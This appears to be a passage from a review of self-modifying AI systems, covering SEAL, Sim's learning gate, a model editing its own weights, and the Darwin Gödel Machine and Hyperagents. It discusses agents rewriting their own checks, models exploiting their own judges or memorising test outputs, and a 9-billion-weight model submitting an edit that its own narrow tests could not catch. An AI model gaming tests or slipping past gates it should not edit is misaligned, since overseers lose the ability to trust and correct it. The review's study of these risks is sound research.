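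In the first version of their 2025 paper, Wang and colleagues reply that a single large network may generalize well, but an agent expanding its capacity over hundreds of edits accumulates a risk that this tendency can't offset. Their evidence is the simulation with losses of 0.409 and 0.350, which is one example of accumulated damage. The theorem doesn't imply that such damage is typical. They also write that no learning guarantee is possible without a cap on capacity. This is too strong, since a test on new cases can still certify a particular edit to a network of any size. The theorem does establish that, without a cap, nobody can promise good generalization in advance for every source of data.

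### Stable data, fair tests and protected gates

Both approaches assume that the test cases represent the agent's working conditions. A robot's own choices can break this assumption. If it stops using a corridor, its log no longer contains cases from there, and if it collects data only on quiet afternoons, its tests provide little evidence about busy mornings. The building may also change. Wu and colleagues point out that giving each new period its own error budget doesn't solve this problem, because the engineers still need a reason to believe that each period's test cases are representative.

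An error budget can't correct for a badly chosen score or test cases that have leaked into training. It also covers only the average score. A new planner might deliver more parcels on almost every trip but injure somebody once in 100,000 trips, and a test with 49,500 cases would probably miss the injury.

The guarantees fail if the agent can rewrite the check. Wang and colleagues therefore require either a gate that the agent can't edit or a rule that every edit to the gate must preserve the same cap. The second option brings back the problem of trusting a successor's standards. In their 2026 paper, they list several ways to protect the gate, including outside approval, hardware limits and a sandbox in which the agent can only propose edits, and concede that each has limits.

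## Language models and coding agents that edit themselves

A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. An agent's behaviour also depends on its harness, the surrounding program that supplies instructions, tools and memory. Since 2025, researchers have built several systems whose output changes their own weights or harness. These systems either try a change and measure the result or apply it without checking, whereas the Gödel machine needs a proof before it changes.

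*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) sorts 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 into three groups, based partly on who checks a change. In the first group, a person reviews every change. In the second, which contains nearly all the papers, an automatic test judges each change, while people audit the results and decide what to deploy. In the third, called closed loops, the system generates, checks and applies its own changes without human review. The classification doesn't record who starts the learning, which varies even among systems with automatic tests.

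### A model that writes its own training data

Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, describe SEAL, a system in which a language model writes the material for its own training. They call this material a self-edit. It may be a list of statements to learn, or a choice of settings such as the learning rate, which determines how large each correction to the weights is. Ordinary fine-tuning then changes the weights. An outer loop trains the model to write better self-edits:

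1. The loop gives the model a new item, such as a passage of text.
2. The model writes a self-edit.
3. The loop fine-tunes a copy of the model on the self-edit.
4. The copy answers test questions about the passage without seeing it.
5. If the copy does well, the loop trains the original model to write more self-edits like this one.

The fifth step teaches the model how to write self-edits, not what the passage contains. The value of a self-edit depends on the model that learns from it, so results from an earlier version of the model go out of date. Zweiger and colleagues therefore generated and scored new self-edits in every round.

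In one experiment, a model with 7 billion weights listed implications of passages from SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions. The loop ran for two rounds of 50 passages and kept the best of five self-edits for each passage. The table shows the model's accuracy on 974 questions about 200 other passages, after it learned from them either one at a time or all together.

| Training material | One passage at a time | 200 passages together |
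|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| The passage and the model's statements, before practice | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| The passage and statements by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| SEAL, after practice | 47.0% | 43.8% |

With one passage at a time, SEAL leads GPT-4.1, a much larger model, by only 0.7 points, or about seven questions. Its 7.3-point improvement over the model's own statements before practice is more convincing. Asking the model for longer self-edits also helped, and practice then added a similar improvement.

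Another experiment used ARC puzzles, in which a solver has to infer a rule from a few pairs of grids. A small model chose its own training settings for each puzzle. The researchers tested it on eight puzzles they had selected because known settings could solve them. Before practice, 8 of its 40 attempts (20 percent) led to a correct answer. After practice on 11 puzzles, 29 of 40 (72.5 percent) did. The model had learned to configure its own training, but not as well as people could, since the known, hand-made settings scored 100 percent.

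In SEAL, the model never decides whether to learn. When a passage arrives, the outer loop prompts the model for a self-edit and trains on it, even if the passage contains nothing new to it. Zweiger and colleagues also tested SEAL on a sequence of passages, keeping every update. Accuracy on earlier passages gradually fell as updates accumulated, although the model didn't collapse completely. SEAL has no protection against this forgetting because its reward covers only the current passage.

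A model could learn to skip harmful updates only if its reward also included a penalty for damage to earlier knowledge. The reward would need to account for time as well, since testing a single self-edit took 30 to 45 seconds and a round of 750 tests took about six hours. Zweiger and colleagues hope that later models will learn when to update their weights, perhaps in the middle of reasoning. They also suggest that a model could write its own test questions for texts that have none. The model would then influence both the update and its test, and it could raise its reward by writing easy questions.

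### A gate that selects what to learn from

In Sim (2025), *When to Ponder*, a signal from inside the model decides when it learns. The model reads computer code in chunks of 512 tokens, which are words or parts of words. It has an added layer whose weights can change while it reads. For each chunk, this layer tries to reconstruct one of the model's internal representations of the text from another. The size of its error is the reconstruction loss L, which the model can calculate without knowing what text comes next. The trigger condition is:

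update if L > τ

If L exceeds the threshold τ, the layer takes one gradient step (a small change to its weights in the direction that reduces L fastest) and the model processes the chunk again. Otherwise the model moves on. A large error suggests that the layer doesn't yet fit this kind of text and may learn from it.

Sim wanted the model to update on half the chunks. The program sets the first threshold from about 16 sample chunks, so that half of them exceed it. After each later chunk, it adjusts the threshold:

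new τ = τ + 0.1 × (r − 0.5) × |τ|

The term r is a running average of how often the model has recently updated. If τ is 2 and r is 60 percent, τ rises to 2.02, which makes the next update slightly less likely. In the experiments, the model updated on 50.2 percent of chunks.

An engineer therefore knows how often this model will learn, but must run it on the same text to find out which chunks it will learn from. The quota also prevents the gate from stopping updates when none are worthwhile. If every chunk is familiar, the threshold falls until about half of them trigger an update. The success-story agent that made its learning instruction rare near the end of its life had no such quota.

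Sim tested the gate on four sizes of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. The table gives each model's loss when predicting Python code (lower is better). The "best half" is the half of the chunks whose updates helped most. Identifying them requires checking the predictions against the actual text.

| Weights | No updates | Random half | Half chosen by the gate | Best half | All chunks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
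| 124 million | 2.324 | 2.017 | 1.977 | 1.935 | 1.716 |
| 355 million | 1.909 | 1.714 | 1.697 | 1.653 | 1.525 |
| 774 million | 2.005 | 1.698 | 1.656 | 1.580 | 1.403 |
| 1.5 billion | 1.875 | 1.625 | 1.576 | 1.518 | 1.384 |

Sim reports that the gate achieved 82 to 89 percent of the improvement that the best half would have given, while a random half achieved 70 to 79 percent. Most of the improvement therefore came from updating at all rather than from choosing when to update. The choice mattered more for unfamiliar material. On Java, which the model hadn't seen when Sim trained the layer, the largest model's loss was 1.95 with the gate and 2.33 with random updates.

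Updating on every chunk gave the lowest loss in every test. In theory, this takes 50 percent more computation in the added layer than gated updating, but running times barely differed in Sim's implementation. Sim ran each experiment only once, so the smaller differences in the table could be due to chance.

An update's real benefit appears only afterwards, so the gate has to predict it. Sim also examined how much the reconstruction loss falls after a gradient step, which is a more direct sign that the layer has learned something. But the model has to make the update before this drop can be measured, so measuring it can't save the computation the update requires.

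### Surprising text and useful text

A large error doesn't always mean there is something useful to learn. In *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?*, Saka (2026) had newer models take a gradient step after every 128 tokens of a book. This lowered one model's loss by 0.171 with a constant learning rate, but by only 0.144 when the steps depended on how surprising the text was. In court opinions, the most surprising tokens were docket numbers, which are hard to predict but rarely worth learning.

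This doesn't refute Sim's gate. Saka's rule changed the size of the steps instead of skipping some, and it roughly halved the average step. The models also had no layer trained for such updates. Still, a designer can't assume that surprise is a good trigger condition.

Updates reduced the loss by 5 to 8 percent in some types of model but by less than 1 percent in others. Saka attributes the smaller reductions to layers that already adapt to a text as the model reads it. A trigger condition that works well in one model may therefore be pointless in another.

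Saka also tried to store specific facts in a model's weights by training it on sentences stating them. After training on 30 facts, the model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 86.5 to 48.5 percent. About 24 of these 38 percentage points came from answers that omitted the required answer marker, and the rest from worse reasoning. The model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, hardly changed, so a retention rule that checked only MMLU would have kept the update.

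A different method did far less damage. The model first classified examples with a rule in its prompt, and Saka then trained it to give the same answers without the rule. After this training, the model followed the rule almost as well as it had with the rule in its prompt, and its GSM8K accuracy changed by at most 1.5 points.

The model could also find the rule by itself. It considered 24 candidate rules about sets of three numbers and chose the yes-or-no questions with the highest expected information. It stopped when it assigned one rule a probability above 90 percent or had used 30 questions. These probabilities therefore determined when the questioning ended, although Saka had set the threshold. A model with 8 billion weights found the correct rule in 80 percent of games, so if it always stored its conclusion, it would learn a wrong rule in about one game in five.

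### A model that rewrites its weights without training

In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (preprint, November 2026), Fan, He and colleagues let a model with 27 billion weights edit a copy of itself, deciding what to change and whether to keep the change. The software blocks gradients and training, so the model has to write code that changes the weights directly.

Researchers start each session, and the software first reports how the model fails on a set of mathematics problems. Many of its answers never finish. On one problem, it repeated the same sentence 549 times until it reached the length limit. The model can run code on its weights up to 200 times. It can also run itself up to 20 times to examine its internal states or compare its edited and unedited versions on the same problems. Its instructions are to leave the weights unchanged if no edit clearly helps.

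The main version of the experiment adds a test on problems that the model can't see or use during the session. The software reserves 300 of these problems. Once the model has settled on an edit, the software tests the edit once on 256 of them and reports the result. The model then replies SUBMIT or WITHDRAW. The test guards against edits that did well only by chance during practice.

The table shows the first eight sessions. The last column compares each submitted edit with the original model on 490 problems that did not appear in any session, with eight answers per problem.

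| Session | Decision | Change on the reserved test | Change on new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Submit | +2.5 points | +0.5 |
| 2 | Submit | +6.6 | +4.0 |
| 3 and 4 | Withdraw, with no edit left to test | – | – |
| 5 and 6 | Withdraw after the test | +0.2 each | – |
| 7 | Withdraw, with no edit left to test | – | – |
| 8 | Submit | +2.5 | +6.6 |

In session 8, the model increased one setting by 0.5 in 48 of its layers. According to the model's explanation, this makes those layers forget earlier text faster, so long reasoning gets stuck less often. Accuracy on the new problems rose from 57.2 to 63.8 percent. Much of the gain probably came from answers that now finished, since the share that ran out of space fell from 33.6 to 26.1 percent. The results of sessions 2 and 8 are very unlikely to be due to chance, but the small gain in session 1 could be.

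The reserved test was a poor guide to the size of an improvement. Sessions 1 and 8 had the same result on it, but their gains on new problems were 0.5 and 6.6 points. The reserved test also had a length limit of 4,096 tokens, compared with 16,384 for the new problems. Fan and colleagues didn't evaluate the edits from sessions 5 and 6 on new problems, so we can't tell whether the model was right to withdraw them.

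Fan and colleagues emphasize that the accuracy of the model in use never fell over the eight sessions. But each session started from the original weights, so the edits didn't build on one another. Each submitted edit replaced the previous one, and the reserved test compared it with the original model instead of the model in use. If session 8 had come before session 2, accuracy would have risen to 63.8 percent and then fallen to 61.3. Three edits can arrive in six orders, and accuracy rises every time in only one of them.

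These sessions also show how hard it is to predict what such a model will do. All eight started with the same weights, instructions and tools, and differed only in the random seed used to sample the model's text. Five ended without a change, and in the other three the model edited different parts of the network, with very different effects.

### Bad edits and failed withdrawals

Fan and colleagues also tested smaller models from the same family, without the reserved test. A model with 2 billion weights made no edits. Every edit that a model with 4 billion weights tested broke its copy, and it undid them all only near the end of its session.

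A model with 9 billion weights submitted an edit that its own tests didn't support, and its accuracy on 200 new problems fell from 47.5 percent to zero. It had tested the edit only on problems it already got wrong, so those tests couldn't show a loss of accuracy. Any reasonable sample of problems would have revealed the damage, so an outer loop with the power to reject edits could easily have prevented it. The reserved test in the main experiment can't block an edit, because the model makes the final decision whatever the result.

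Fan and colleagues conclude that the ability to improve oneself this way emerges with scale. Their evidence is thin, since each smaller model had only one session on its own weights and all the models belong to one family. The 27-billion-parameter model also failed to find a useful edit in most of its sessions, so a smaller model that failed once might still succeed with more attempts.

In an earlier session, the 27-billion-parameter model decided to withdraw its edit and included code to delete it in its final message. The software didn't run code from final messages, so the edit stayed on disk. Fan and colleagues counted the session as a withdrawal because that was the model's stated decision. In a deployed system, the unwanted edit might have taken effect.

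The model could also partly repair a damaged copy of itself. Fan and colleagues overwrote a small block of the copy's weights with noise, and the copy then solved no problems. The original model examined the copy, found a matrix with abnormally large values and capped them. It also changed 19 other matrices. The repaired copy solved 33 percent of new problems, compared with 58.5 percent for the original. It would have solved 55 percent if the model had changed only the damaged matrix. The model's tests had correctly shown that the whole edit helped, but not that most of its parts were unnecessary or harmful. In the later sessions with a reserved test, the model's instructions were to test the parts of an edit separately.

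Fan and colleagues imagine robots that rewrite themselves between periods of work. They recommend evaluating every new version for safety and having a person confirm it before use.

### Coding agents that rewrite their harness

Other systems leave the language model's weights alone and change the code around it. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes coding agents that modify their own code, with tests in place of the proofs that a Gödel machine needs:

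1. An outer loop selects one or more agents from an archive of earlier agents.
2. Each selected agent changes its own code, which produces a new agent.
3. The outer loop tests the new agents.
4. It adds suitable ones to the archive and discards the others.

The archive lets the system keep changes that don't help immediately. Suppose agent A solves 30 of 100 tasks. Its descendant B solves only 28 but has a better tool for searching files. A system that kept only the best agent would discard B. If B enters the archive, a later agent can build on the search tool and perhaps solve 40 tasks. A harmful change affects only the agents that descend from it, and the outer loop can always return to an earlier agent.

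A coding test measures only how well the new agent does now, whereas a Gödel machine's proof also covers the effects of later rewrites. The Huxley-Gödel Machine judges agents by their descendants, which is meant to reduce this difference. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes this measure as an approximation to the Gödel machine's ideal. The measure still depends on the tasks in the test, and it takes time because an agent needs descendants before it can be judged.

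Agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine write their own modifications, but they can't change how the outer loop selects parents or maintains the archive, so they don't decide when to modify themselves or whether the result is kept. Engineers can stop the process by no longer selecting agents, whatever code those agents have written.

### Agents that edit the way they improve

An agent that gets better at programming may also get better at rewriting its own code, since both are programming tasks, but getting better at translating poetry doesn't help in the same way. *Hyperagents* (2026) addresses this by making the improvement procedure editable. Each agent is a single program that combines a task agent, which does the work, with a meta agent, which modifies existing agents and generates new ones. The combined agent can rewrite both parts, so a change may affect how it makes all its later changes.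 For example, it could start recording which modifications failed and consult that record before trying another.

*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) credits Hyperagents with better performance across several domains and calls the approach fully open-ended. But Hyperagents still explores the way the Darwin Gödel Machine does, by branching new agents off from an archive. Its agents have more control over what they change, and an engineer can predict less about those changes from the original code because the procedure that produced the first modification may have been replaced by the tenth.

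A related system, Gödel Agent, replaces parts of its program while the program is running. Live-SWE-Agent, which solves software problems, changes its own tools during a task. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* describes it as the first software agent to do this continuously and autonomously. Live-SWE-Agent comes closer than the archive systems to choosing when to modify itself, because it doesn't wait for an outer loop to select it.

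### Scores that agents can exploit

An agent can raise its score by getting better at the task or by exploiting a weakness in the test. For example, if the test checks only ten known inputs, a coding agent could store the ten correct outputs instead of solving the problem. An outer loop that selects agents by score alone would keep that agent and build on it.

This problem already occurs in systems that judge their own work. Chen and colleagues report that models that supply their own rewards learn to exploit their own judges, and that automated research systems write fluent papers whose claims are hard to check. They also find that self-improvement works better where the check is more reliable. Checks range from a formal verifier, the strongest, to a model's unaided evaluation of its own work, the weakest.

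They think the most consequential case would be a closed loop that also rewrites its own definition of "better", but they found little published work on such systems. Their survey can't show what companies do privately, and companies may have the most advanced systems.

Code tests are fairly reliable because a computer can run them, but they omit any requirement that nobody has written down. A fixed outer loop prevents an agent from changing the tests, but the agent can still find a flaw in them, and each new generation is another chance to find one.

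### The case for letting the agent decide

Liu and van der Schaar propose in *Position* that an agent should assess its own abilities, plan its learning and evaluate the results, because a fixed learning loop can stop suiting the agent as it improves. They think many of the necessary components already exist. They define planning as deciding what and how to learn, so they say less about when to learn. They also leave open how people and agents should divide these responsibilities.

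Dupoux, LeCun and Malik propose a controller that would address timing more directly by switching learning on and off. Sim's gate resembles a very simple version of this controller, with one signal and one switch. In both designs people write the switching rule, so an engineer could study it in advance.

So far, the experiments offer only modest support for triggers that depend on the agent's state. Sim's gate did somewhat better than random timing, and Saka's surprise rule did worse than a constant rate. But good timing could not have helped much in these experiments. Updating on every chunk gave Sim's models their best results and took hardly any extra time, so an agent had little reason to wait.

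SEAL's series of passages would be a better test, because each update takes longer and can damage what the model learned before. Researchers could let the model skip passages and reward it for accuracy on all of them. They could compare its choices with a fixed schedule and with random skipping, using the same number of updates for each. If the model's choices led to higher accuracy, that would be direct evidence that it could choose when to learn.

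In the systems below, either people or a fixed procedure starts the learning.

| System | Who or what starts the learning | Who or what writes the change | Who or what decides to keep it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEAL | The outer loop, when a new passage or puzzle arrives | The model writes the training data or settings, and fine-tuning changes the weights | The outer loop rewards self-edits that work; in the series of passages, every update stays |
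| Sim's gate | The layer's error, compared with a threshold that a fixed formula adjusts | A gradient step | Nobody tests the update before it takes effect |
| Self-rewriting of weights | Researchers, who open a session | The model, in code that it writes | The model, after one reserved test in the main experiment |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The outer loop, which selects an agent | The selected agent | The outer loop, which tests the new agent and maintains the archive |
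| Hyperagents | The outer loop, as in the Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent, which can also rewrite its method of making changes | The outer loop, through tests and an archive |
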